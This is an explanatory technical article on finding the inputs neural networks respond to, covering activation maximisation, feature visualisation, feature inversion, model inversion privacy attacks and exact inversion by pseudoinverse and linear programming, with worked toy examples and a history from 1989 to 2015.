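# Finding the inputs a neural network responds to: activation maximisation, feature visualisation, model inversion and exact inversion

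## What it means to ask which inputs a network responds to

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Its makers train it by adjusting its weights, which may number in the millions or billions, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Computing the output for a given input is then routine. Finding the inputs that would produce a given output is harder, and researchers have tried to do it for quite different reasons.

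Activation maximisation is a search for an input that makes the value of some part of a network as large as possible, which helps show what that part detects. Feature visualisation adds constraints to this search so that people can interpret the resulting image. Privacy researchers study model inversion attacks, in which someone with access to a trained model reconstructs private information about its training data. Exact inversion, a smaller line of work, solves the network's equations for the inputs that give a chosen output, with a guarantee that the answer is correct. These methods answer different questions, but they are similar enough that their results are easily confused. For instance, an image that gets the highest possible score for a certain person's face need not resemble any photograph in the training set.

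### Networks, gradients and preimages

A feed-forward network passes its numbers through a series of layers in one direction, without loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple function F to every entry. In essence this is the rule that Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, give for image networks:

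a_next = F(W·a + b)

The usual choice of F is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when the input to its ReLU is positive. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the final scores into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as class probabilities. A researcher can single out one number that such a network computes: the output of a neuron, the average over a channel (a grid of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image), a class score, or a weighted combination of a whole layer. Any of these can be called a "unit".

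Training relies on the gradient, the list of derivatives that gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes it by the chain rule, working back from the output layer by layer. With the weights held fixed, the same procedure yields the derivative of a unit's value a(x) with respect to the input x. That is one number per pixel, positive where a brighter pixel would raise the unit's value. Gradient ascent on the input starts somewhere, often at random noise, and repeats the step

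x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

with a step size η that the experimenter chooses by trial. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out how close this is to training, except that the image changes and the weights do not. The surface to climb generally has many peaks, so the most one can expect, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, is a local maximum.

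As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so its gradient is constant. The part of input space where a given set of neurons is active is called a linear region. At the border of a region, some neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps. Where no active neuron feeds the unit, the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

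The preimage of an output y is the set of all inputs that the network maps to it, {x : f(x) = y}. A function is injective if every preimage contains at most one input, and image classifiers are far from injective. CaffeNet, a common test network in visualisation papers, takes in 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers, and returns 1,000 scores. A typical output that it can produce has infinitely many inputs in its preimage, while some lists of 1,000 numbers have an empty preimage.

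### Four questions

Activation maximisation looks for the input that maximises a unit's activation. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. Such images are called the cell's preferred stimuli. One way to find them for a unit in an artificial network is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks of this method. The collection may not contain the most informative images, and if a photograph of a bird on a branch scores highest, it is unclear whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. A synthetic input gives the experimenter more control, but it still describes the unit only at its extreme and doesn't show which inputs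 produce middling values.

One can instead fix an output and look for some or all of the inputs that produce it, which together form its preimage. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers of handwritten digits. One of its two methods works backwards from the desired class probabilities. It takes logarithms to undo the softmax, undoes the activation function, and then applies the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix, which gives the shortest input that solves the layer's equations, or the best approximation if there is no solution. It then adds a random vector from the matrix's null space, which contains the vectors that the matrix maps to zero, and repeats the procedure one layer down. Finally, it runs the network forwards to check the result. The resulting images scored at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for every other.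 Images from a one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, while those from two- and six-layer networks looked like noise, even though these networks were more accurate on validation data (95.4% and 96.9%, against 91.5%).

The method needs invertible activation functions, which rules out ReLU because it sends every negative number to zero. To keep the calculation stable, Pattichis and colleagues discard the smallest singular values of ill-conditioned weight matrices. This makes the inverse approximate, so the final check is necessary, and their claim that the method generates all the inputs with the chosen output is too strong.

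Feature inversion starts from the activations that a particular input produced in some layer and tries to reconstruct that input, to find out how much of it can be recovered. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, found that several layers of an image network keep photographically accurate information about the picture. They also note that a layer usually discards something, such as the exact viewpoint or the lighting, so many images produce the same activations. They show four different reconstructions from the same 1,000 numbers in a network's last layer, and the differences among them reveal what the layer ignores. A recent method of this kind, *FeatInv* (2025), uses a diffusion model (an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture) to map a layer's activations back to images probabilistically.

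The remaining question is which inputs were in the training data. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, define a model inversion attack as finding a reverse map that recovers the training data from a trained model and whatever prior knowledge the attacker has. The attacker never sees the true data; researchers use it only afterwards, to measure how close the reconstruction came. The maximum of a unit, the preimage of an output and the set of images behind a hidden code are all properties of the function, so anyone with the weights could in principle work them out. But which examples went into training is a fact about the function's history. If two different training sets happened to lead to identical weights, which one the makers had used could not be determined from the weights.

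Privacy researchers use the phrase "model inversion" for more than one result. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, distinguishes data reconstruction from "training class inference", which recovers a representative record for a class. Such a record is a privacy breach if the class is one person's face, but hardly more than a feature visualisation if the class is "dog". *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit the explanations some systems give along with their predictions, also addresses whose data the attacker recovers. Several of these attacks reconstruct the image a user just submitted, and they can succeed even if the model never memorised that image. They are called model inversion, but are in substance feature inversion.

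### The objective that the search methods share

Nearly all the searches solve one problem:

minimise over x: loss(f(x), target) + λR(x)

Here f(x) is the quantity the experimenter reads from the network, the loss measures how far it is from what the experimenter wants, R(x) is a penalty on implausible inputs, and λ is the penalty's weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi use this form, but with the constant multiplying the loss instead of the penalty, to handle both feature inversion and activation maximisation with one algorithm. For inversion, their loss is the squared distance between the activations of x and the recorded activations, divided by the squared length of the recorded activations. For activation maximisation, it is minus the inner product of the activations with a vector that selects the component of interest, so a smaller loss means a larger activation. If the vector instead holds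 the positive activations of a reference photograph, the search exaggerates whatever the network already detects in the photograph, and they call the result a caricature.

| Method | What f(x) is | Target | Usual loss | Usual R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | one unit | as large as possible | minus the unit's value | none, or a limit on pixel size |
| Feature visualisation | one unit | as large as possible | minus the unit's value | smoothness, or an image generator |
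| Feature inversion | a layer's activations | those recorded from one input | squared distance | smoothness, or an image generator |
| Search for a stated output | the network's output | the stated output | squared distance | often none |
| Model inversion attack on a classifier | class probabilities | the label under attack | classification loss | a generator trained on public images |

*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most model inversion research targets classifiers, typically by adjusting the input until the classification loss for the target label is small. To run this search directly, an attacker needs white-box access, which means access to the weights and hence the gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit queries and read the outputs, and so has to estimate the gradient from many queries or use a search method that doesn't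 need gradients.

The search needs the term R(x) because, on images, an unconstrained ascent tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the unit but looks like nothing recognisable. In probabilistic terms, R(x) is a prior, an assumption about which inputs are plausible. If the loss is −log p(label | x) and λR(x) is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of meeting the image x, their sum is −log p(x, label). Its minimum is the most probable image given the label. Nguyen and colleagues interpret visualisation this way. In privacy research, the earliest model inversion attack that Fang and colleagues describe applied the same idea to a linear model for dosing the drug warfarin. It picked the patient's most probable genotype, given the dose and some other facts about the patient.

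Researchers differ over what to choose as f(x) when the target is a class. Qin and colleagues recommend the raw score from before the softmax, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. Nguyen and colleagues consider the probability's dependence on other classes an advantage. An image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, perhaps even more strongly, whereas maximising the probability favours an image that separates the two. The raw score is therefore more suitable for seeing what excites a unit, and the probability for seeing what distinguishes it from other units.

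Two families of methods do not fit the formula. One trains a second network to invert the original. The search takes place once, over the second network's weights, and each later inversion is a single quick calculation. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that such a network may return an average of the preimage. The other family, exact inversion, has no loss to reduce because every input it returns satisfies f(x) = y.

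### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that the inputs fill the unit square. One may think of them as an image of two pixels. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
y = h1 + 4·h2

The lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 0.5 cut the square into four linear regions, with one formula for y in each.

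| Active neurons | Output y | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 − 1 | (1, 1) |
| h2 only | 4x1 − 4x2 − 2 | (4, −4) |
| h1 and h2 | 5x1 − 3x2 − 3 | (5, −3) |

Suppose we maximise y by gradient ascent from (0.6, 0.9) with η = 0.1, resetting any coordinate that leaves the square to the nearest edge. At the starting point the sum of the inputs is 1.5 and their difference is −0.3, so only h1 is active and y = 0.5. The first step adds 0.1 to both coordinates and gives (0.7, 1). x2 is now at its maximum, so the next three steps increase only x1 and reach (1, 1), where y = 1. The search stops there because every small move within the square lowers y.

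At (0.8, 0.1) the sum is 0.9 and the difference is 0.7, so only h2 is active and y = 0.8. One step adds 0.4 to x1 and subtracts 0.4 from x2. This gives (1.2, −0.3), which is outside the square, so the reset moves the point to (1, 0). There h1 = 0, h2 = 0.5 and y = 2, the largest value in the square. At (0.2, 0.2) both neurons are off and the gradient is (0, 0), so the search stays where it started.

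The result of a search depends on where it starts. No neuron is active in 7/16 of the square, and a search that starts there does not move. Searches from another 7/16 end at the lesser peak at (1, 1). Only searches from the remaining 1/8, the triangle where h2 is active, reach the true maximum. Someone who ran a few searches and got (1, 1) each time might well conclude that this unit detects two bright pixels, when it responds most strongly to a bright pixel beside a dark one.

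We can find the inputs that give y = 0.5 without a search by setting each formula in the table equal to 0.5 and keeping the part of the resulting line that lies in that formula's region. Algorithms for larger ReLU networks build on the same region-by-region idea. When only h1 is active, the solutions are the segment of x1 + x2 = 1.5 from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5). When both neurons are active, they are the segment of 5x1 − 3x2 = 3.5 from (1, 0.5) to (0.8125, 0.1875). When only h2 is active, they are the segment of x1 − x2 = 0.625 from (0.8125, 0.1875) to (0.625, 0). When neither is active, y is 0, so there are no solutions. The exact preimage is therefore a bent path of three joined segments, and no other input in the square gives 0.5. The same procedure for y = 3 gives the empty set, which proves that no input gives y = 3, whereas a failed search would only suggest it.

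The path also shows that averaging two inputs with the same output can give an input with a much lower output. The points (0.75, 0.75) and (0.625, 0) both give y = 0.5, but their average, (0.6875, 0.375), gives y = 0.0625.

Feature inversion has more information to work with, since it starts from h1 and h2 separately. If h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.2, both neurons are active, so x1 + x2 = 1.1 and x1 − x2 = 0.7, and the input must be (0.9, 0.2). If h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, we know only that x1 + x2 = 1.5 and x1 − x2 is at most 0.5, so the whole first segment of the path remains possible. Whether the hidden layer determines the input therefore depends on which neurons the input activates, even in a network this small.

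Suppose that (0.75, 0.75), which lies on the first segment of the path, was a training point. Nothing in the network distinguishes it, because y and its gradient are the same there as at every other point inside that segment. An attacker who maximises y ends at one of the two corners and misses it. An attacker who looks for y = 0.5 and adds the smoothness penalty R(x) = (x1 − x2)², assuming that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, finds it exactly, because it is the only point on the path with equal coordinates. With the penalty R(x) = x1² + x2², which favours dark images, and a small λ, the best input lies close to (0.625, 0). The network is the same in both cases, so the difference between the two answers comes from the attacker's assumption about the data. Large networks can hold more about their training data than this one, and *SoK* observes that classic attacks often aim at what a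 model has memorised. Even so, much of the detail in a convincing reconstruction may come from the prior.

### How surveys divide the field

Surveys of visualisation and surveys of privacy attacks mostly cover these searches separately. Qin and colleagues sort visualisation methods into four families: activation maximisation; "network inversion", another name for feature inversion; deconvolutional networks, which project a layer's activations back onto the input image; and network dissection, which matches neurons to labelled concepts such as objects and textures. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) groups feature inversion and activation maximisation under "feature analysis". In its review of earlier work, *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) also puts the two under a single heading, and describes both as essentially the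 problem of inverting the network's function.

The privacy surveys classify attacks by what the attacker has and wants. Fang and colleagues divide them by the attacker's access, the type of data (tables, images, text or graphs) and the attacked model's task. Zhou and colleagues divide them first by type of data, then by whether they optimise an input or train an inverse network, and last by whether they are white-box or black-box. Another survey, *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, also treats model inversion as a matter of privacy, security and trust.

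Papers that compare the two literatures distinguish them in different ways. *VITAL* (2025), a paper on feature visualisation, distinguishes them by scope, saying that model inversion recovers information only about classes, while feature visualisation can address any component of a network. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) groups activation maximisation with feature inversion and treats adversarial optimisation, the search for small changes to an image that greatly change the output, as closely related. *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (2025) says that inversion began as a tool for interpretation and was later found to expose training data. That history fits image classifiers better than it fits the warfarin attack, which came from research on genomic privacy and dealt with tables of patient data.

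In a 2026 survey in *Complex & Intelligent Systems*, Naseem, Ye and Qi argue that feature visualisation and model inversion share a very similar framework, which people can put to beneficial or harmful use, and they call both "feature inversion". They add that the two usually conflict for whoever trains the model, because feature visualisation helps people understand it and model inversion threatens the privacy of its data. The methods' shared objective supports the claim that their frameworks are similar. The name is less apt, because "feature inversion" already meant reconstructing an input from its activations, and the wider sense covers both an image that excites a unit and a record of a real person.

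## The first inversions, by gradient descent and in closed form (1989–1999)

Researchers began to invert neural networks almost as soon as backpropagation made them practical to train. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a Usenet post, traces the idea to 1986, when R. J. Williams trained a network on NETtalk, a database of English words and their pronunciations, and then propagated the errors one step further back than training requires, to the input layer. Linden came upon the procedure independently. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed it into a method for any continuous multilayer network. The method searches for an input that brings the network's output as close as possible to a given target.

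### Gradient descent on the input

The method reduces half the squared distance between the network's output and the target t,

E(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − t‖²

while the weights stay as training left them. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, so that z1 = W1·x + b1, z2 = W2·F(z1) + b2 and f(x) = F(z2). Each round of the search computes

d2 = (f(x) − t) ∘ F′(z2)
d1 = (W2ᵀ·d2) ∘ F′(z1)
x ← x − η·W1ᵀ·d1

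where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and ᵀ turns the rows of a matrix into columns. The Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, a research program of the 1990s, included this routine, and the header of SNNS's *kr inversion* file credits it to Kindermann and Linden. According to *The Algorithm* (1995), a page of the simulator's manual, the search starts from a uniform pattern, with the same value at every input, and stops when the output is within a set distance of the target.

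Linden and Kindermann found that the answer is not unique and depends on the starting point. Much of this follows from the last line of the calculation, where every change to x is W1ᵀ times some vector. Each change is therefore a combination of the rows of W1, which is perpendicular to the null space of W1, so the search leaves the part of the starting input in that null space unchanged.

For a single linear neuron with weights W = [1 1] and a target output of 2, gradient descent with η = 0.25 moves the input from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.75), and converges on (1, 1). Starting from (3, 0), it converges on (2.5, −0.5). Both inputs produce the target output, and each search leaves the difference x1 − x2 unchanged.

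The effect is large for images. Pattichis and Pattichis (2024), in *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis using Vector Spaces*, inverted classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each (28 × 28). They started from a training image, or from the average of all the training images of a digit, then trained the pixels with the network's weights frozen. Their one-layer network has ten outputs, so gradient steps can alter the image in at most ten of its 784 independent directions. Most of each final picture came from the starting image, so its resemblance to a digit is weak evidence that the network requires anything digit-like.

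In the same Usenet thread as Linden, DeMers (1992) explains that if a smooth network has n inputs and a smaller number m of outputs, the inputs that produce a given output (its preimage) normally form a finite number of separate pieces, each with n − m dimensions. Getting a single answer requires choosing a piece and then a point on it. In a follow-up (1992), DeMers adds that derivative-based methods stay on the piece where they started, because they cannot pass through a point where the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input) loses rank. This is strictly true only for very small steps, but it helps explain why running the search longer doesn't find the rest of the preimage.

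### What engineers did with inversion

Many uses of inversion need only one answer. Linden's message describes planning by inversion, in which a network learns to predict the state that follows an action, and a search on its input then finds the action that brings the system closest to the desired state. He and his colleagues used this to track targets and to balance a pole on a cart. Inversion also produced training data. A search can find inputs close to the boundary between two classes, a person labels them correctly, and retraining on these examples moves the boundary. J. N. Hwang and colleagues based a procedure called query learning on this idea in 1990.

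Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999) surveyed inversion methods in *Inversion of feedforward neural networks*. They cover evolutionary methods, which evolve many candidate inputs together and so find many solutions in one run. They also cover constrained inversion, in which the solution must belong to a specified set, and report that alternating between inverting the network and enforcing the constraint often works. Their applications include sonar performance, the security of electrical power systems, control and query learning.

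Testing a network's reliability is more demanding, because the tester wants to know how far the preimage extends. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, complain that gradient descent finds only "random inversions", which the user cannot control. They therefore turn the target into a constraint:

minimise c(x) subject to f(x) = t, with every input between a lower and an upper limit

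The user chooses c. If c is the value of one pixel, minimising and then maximising it gives that pixel's range within the preimage. If c is the distance to a reference input r, minimising it gives the member of the preimage nearest to r.

Linden and Kindermann had approached the nearest-input problem with a penalty, minimising ‖f(x) − t‖² + λ‖x − r‖². Lu and colleagues object that this has no accurate solution unless r already gives the target output. The single neuron with weights [1 1] is an example. With a target of 2 and r = (0, 0), the best input has both coordinates equal to 2/(2 + λ), so for λ = 0.5 the output is 1.6. The error shrinks as λ does, so the penalty is an approximation and not the mistake that Lu and colleagues suggest. Every later method that adds a term R(x) to its loss involves the same compromise.

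Lu and colleagues' solver is also approximate. It replaces each sigmoid (an S-shaped activation function) with a chain of straight segments so that a version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, can handle the equations. This leaves small errors in the output, and the answer may not be the best one overall. The solver is also slower than gradient descent, taking about 8 seconds rather than 0.02 seconds per inversion for a network with 35 inputs. For a network with 256 inputs, it takes about 14 minutes.

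Lu and colleagues tested a network that classified irises from four measurements of the flower and got at least 93.3% of each species right on test data. They computed 240 inversions for the species *setosa*. The network classified all 240 as *setosa*, though each had at least one measurement close to zero, which no real iris could have. A second network read handwritten digits from postal codes. It classified all 300 of its inversions as digits, though the researchers could not recognise a digit in any of them. This network had been trained on only 500 images and got only 78.1% of the standard test set right, but far more accurate networks later accepted such "fooling images" too.

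The same paper reports retraining on inversions for a two-input problem, where the network had to mark out a triangle. Four rounds of retraining added 56 inversions to the original 40 random points, and the resulting boundary fitted the triangle better than one learned from 200 random points. Errors in the boundary are easy to see in two dimensions, but for images someone would have to label every inversion, and most would be noise.

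### Rossen's closed form

Lu and colleagues state that the inverse mapping has no closed-form expression, since one output has many inputs. Yet Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, had already given a formula that computes one of these inputs directly and many of the others by simple addition. His network has a hidden layer, no biases, and a bipolar sigmoid, whose values lie between −1 and +1. A common version is F(z) = (1 − e^(−z))/(1 + e^(−z)), with the inverse F⁻¹(y) = ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)). The network computes

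y = F(W2·F(W1·x))

and the formula undoes these operations in reverse order:

1. Apply F⁻¹ to the output y, which gives the numbers that the output neurons received.
2. Multiply by the pseudoinverse W2⁺, which gives a set of hidden values that would produce them.
3. Apply F⁻¹ to the hidden values.
4. Multiply by W1⁺, which gives the input.

In one line, x = W1⁺·F⁻¹(W2⁺·F⁻¹(y)). A deeper network needs one more pair of operations for each layer.

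The pseudoinverse comes from the singular value decomposition, W = U·S·Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions in its output. W maps each input direction to the matching output direction and scales it by a singular value, found on the diagonal of S. The pseudoinverse, W⁺ = V·S⁺·Uᵀ, maps each output direction with a nonzero singular value back to its input direction and divides by that value. The columns of V that W sends to zero span the null space.

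If the earlier neuron with W = [1 1] now has a sigmoid and its output is 0.7616, undoing the sigmoid gives 2, to two decimal places. The only singular value is √2, with input direction (1, 1)/√2, so W⁺ is the column (½, ½) and the formula returns x = (1, 1). The null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1), and adding any of them gives another solution, (1 + k, 1 − k), such as (2, 0) or (4, −2). The pseudoinverse gives the shortest solution, which gradient descent also reached from (0, 0).

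Rossen proposes using this freedom when the input from the formula is physically impossible or otherwise unsuitable. One can define an objective function and look for the null-space vector that lowers it most, without changing the output. He acknowledges that the null space of W1 may contain only some of the input changes that leave the whole network's output the same. Later layers can add others, and these may form a curved set.

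Linden objected that a direct calculation seemed impossible for a many-to-one mapping, and that Rossen had left out the thresholds, another name for biases. DeMers replied that one has to select one of the solutions. The thresholds can be handled by subtracting each layer's bias before applying the pseudoinverse.

### When the formula works

The formula can invert the sigmoid only if every output, and every hidden value it computes along the way, lies strictly between −1 and +1. It can therefore fail even for an output that the network can itself produce, although Rossen expects it to yield some input for any such output. Suppose W2 = [2 1] and the hidden values are (0.9, 0.9), so the output neuron receives 2.7. The pseudoinverse turns 2.7 into the shortest solution, (1.08, 0.54), but the sigmoid cannot produce 1.08. Subtracting 0.18 times the null-space vector (1, −2) would bring back (0.9,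 0.9), a longer solution that the sigmoid can produce.

Rossen also requires a "convergent" architecture, with at least as many inputs as outputs and with the rank of W1 (its number of nonzero singular values) no smaller than that of W2. These conditions aren't quite enough to ensure that the computed input reproduces the output, though he considers them sufficient. A network with two inputs, each feeding one hidden neuron, a third hidden neuron with no incoming weights, and an output neuron that adds all three has ranks of 2 and 1, as required. To deliver 0.9 to the output neuron, the formula gives hidden values of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The third neuron is always at 0, so the sum is only 0.6, although the inputs could have produced (0.45, 0.45, 0), which sums to 0.9. DeMers sets a stricter requirement, that no layer may have more units than the one before it. If each weight matrix also has full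 rank, every layer's linear equations have a solution.

Even then the calculation may be unstable, because dividing by a small singular value magnifies any error. Suppose a layer multiplies one hidden value by 1 and another by 0.01. If its outputs are 0.5 and 0.005, both hidden values are 0.5. If the second output rises by 0.02, to 0.025, the second hidden value becomes 2.5, far outside the sigmoid's range. Rossen's rule of thumb is that once the singular values differ by much more than a factor of ten, small random changes to the output will often leave it with no computable inverse.

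### The same idea on SELU networks

Pattichis and Pattichis describe a layer in the same terms. They call the null space of its weight matrix the "rejected signal" and the perpendicular directions the "signal", so every image splits into a part the layer uses and a part it discards. For invertible activation functions they give x = W⁺·F⁻¹(output), which is Rossen's formula for one layer. In their one-layer MNIST network, the largest singular value was 7.22 times the smallest, within Rossen's limit.

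The two methods that Pattichis and colleagues published in March 2026 correspond closely to the two approaches of 1989 and 1990. Their forward method starts from a random image and uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, whose standard step is

x ← x − (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹·Jᵀ·(f(x) − t)

where J is the Jacobian, I the identity matrix and μ a number that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. When μ is large, this is a small step of ordinary gradient descent. As μ approaches zero, the matrix in front of the error approaches J⁺, so the step applies a pseudoinverse to the network's local linear approximation. The method needs only derivatives and therefore works on any differentiable network. With at most 30 iterations it inverted two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Their accuracies on MNIST were 95.7% and 99.8%, and the images that received near-certain scores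 looked like noise, the more accurate network's even more so.

The backward method applies the layer-by-layer inversion described earlier to fully connected networks with one, two and six linear layers. Pattichis and colleagues present the use of the null space as a key innovation and do not cite Rossen, who had used the first layer's null space. Their method adds a random null-space vector at every layer, an inverse for the softmax and a limit on instability. A random vector added at a deeper layer changes the hidden values, and after the next inverse activation it can lead to inputs that no straight line through the first solution would reach.

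The noise-like images are evidence that a network can accept an input that doesn't look like a digit. The paper attributes the increasing randomness of the images to the greater complexity of the deeper networks. This explanation is less certain, because the method also adds noise once per layer, so the six-layer network received it six times and the one-layer network once. Separating the two effects would require comparing the networks without added noise.

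### Does it generate all possible inputs?

Four steps of the backward method rule out the claim that it generates every input with the chosen class probabilities.

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method fixes that constant by making the scores average zero, which excludes every image whose scores have a different average. For two classes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it uses the scores 2.30 and −2.30 and excludes images with scores of 3.30 and −1.30, which give the same probabilities.

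SELU, the activation function in these networks, makes the omission worse. It multiplies positive numbers by about 1.05 and turns a negative z into 1.758·(e^z − 1), which never falls below −1.758. A SELU also follows the last linear layer, so a score of −2.30 is impossible and the inversion fails, although 3.30 and −1.30 are within SELU's range. When the scores average zero, this happens whenever a class's probability is less than about 1/5.8 of the geometric mean of all the classes' probabilities. In the hidden layers, the pseudoinverse or the added noise can also push a value below the limit. An error from the algorithm therefore doesn't prove that the preimage is empty.

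The method misses more solutions because it discards small singular values. Suppose it drops those smaller than a hundredth of the largest, and a layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.001. The input (0.5, 0.5) produces the output (0.5, 0.0005). Given that output, the method returns the input (0.5, 0), which produces (0.5, 0). The output is almost right, but the returned input is far from (0.5, 0.5), which was the only exact solution.

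The sampling covers only a small part of the remaining solutions. The random coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the method scales the resulting noise by the length of the pseudoinverse solution. The null space of the one-layer network has at least 774 dimensions. If the coefficients are independent and normally distributed, nearly every noise vector has a length close to 0.1 × √774, or 2.8, before scaling. The samples therefore lie in a thin shell, and the method almost never finds solutions much nearer or farther away. A larger standard deviation would only move the shell outward. The published algorithm also does not keep pixel values within the range of real images, so it can miss valid images and return inputs that are not images.

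### Why ReLU defeats the method

All this depends on recovering a neuron's input from its output. This is possible with SELU, for outputs within its range, and with leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero. With ReLU, it is possible only for active neurons. If a layer's output is (0.5, 0), the first neuron's input was exactly 0.5, but the second's may have been 0, −1 or −1,000. We know only that it was at most zero, and a pseudoinverse cannot handle this inequality because it only solves equations.

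Choosing a value, such as 0, for each inactive neuron would make the formula work again, but it would rule out most solutions and sometimes all of them. One layer further back, the pseudoinverse often returns negative hidden values, which a ReLU cannot output. One then has to add a null-space vector that makes every hidden value non-negative, and random noise is unlikely to produce one when there are hundreds of neurons.

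Equations for the active neurons and inequalities for the inactive ones together describe a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. In 1999, Frédéric Maire published a method for carrying polyhedra back through a network, and Lu and colleagues applied linear programming to sigmoid networks. Pattichis and Pattichis recognised in 2024 that activation functions that can leave neurons inactive require convex polytopes instead of vector spaces, and the 2026 paper lists linear programming for ReLU networks as work in progress.

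## Activation maximisation in deep networks, and the images that fooled them (2009–2015)

Researchers who trained deep networks in the late 2000s wanted to describe hidden units by their preferred stimuli, as neuroscientists do with cells in the visual cortex. This is easy in the first layer, where a unit has one weight per pixel and its weights can be displayed as a picture. A unit in the third layer has weights only on the outputs of the second, so its weights do not form a picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed finding such a unit's preferred stimulus by gradient ascent on the input, and called the technique "activation maximization".

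### Maximising hidden units

The method solves

maximise h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the weighted sum that the unit receives, plus its bias, and ρ is the average length of the images in the dataset. The constraint is necessary because a first-layer unit computes h(x) = w·x + b, which one could increase forever by making x longer. With the length fixed, the best input is x = ρ·w/‖w‖, the unit's own weights on a different scale. The method therefore reproduces the familiar first-layer pictures and extends them to deeper layers. It works as follows:

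1. Fill the image with independent random values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute h(x) and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step along the gradient.
4. Rescale x to the length ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until h(x) hardly increases any more.
6. Start again from new random images, nine in all, and keep the result with the highest activation.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network that learn without labels. A deep belief network is a stack of layers in which each learns to model the activity of the one below. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore its input from a corrupted copy. The researchers trained these networks on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits and 100,000 natural-image patches of 12 × 12 pixels. On digits, some third-layer units responded most strongly to patterns that looked like incomplete digits. On natural patches, units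 in the second and third layers responded most strongly to gratings and corners. The researchers also tested each pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

Most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels, and they suggested that its response might have only one peak. The agreement is weaker evidence of this than it seems, since all nine searches began from the same kind of noise. Two images of uniform noise between 0 and 1 are about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in a space of 784 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The searches therefore explored only a small part of the space. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single pattern.

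A deep belief network can also generate images, so Erhan and colleagues compared the two approaches. They fixed one hidden unit at 1 and sampled images from the network. The samples looked like digits, while activation maximisation produced what looked like parts of images. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(unit on | x) = p(x | unit on) · p(unit on) / p(x)

Activation maximisation increases the left-hand side, and p(x) is in the denominator on the right, so an improbable image can still score highest. Suppose the unit is on for 1% of images. For an image that is 50 times more common when the unit is on than overall, the left-hand side is 0.5. For another image that is 99 times more common, it is 0.99, even if that image is a million times rarer overall than the first.

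### Class scores and the L2 penalty

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier with 1.2 million training photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Since the network had learned from labels, they knew which output unit stood for which class. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

maximise over x: S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

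Here S_c(x) is the score of class c before the softmax, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, known as the L2 penalty. The network worked on images with the average training image subtracted, so the researchers started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end.

If the score were linear, S_c(x) = w·x + b, the best image would be w/(2λ), so the penalty would determine its length but not its direction. The L2 penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior in which every pixel is independent. It penalises extreme values but ignores how the pixels fit together, so shuffling them would leave the penalty unchanged. The images still had some recognisable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, although a feature often appeared several times in one image.

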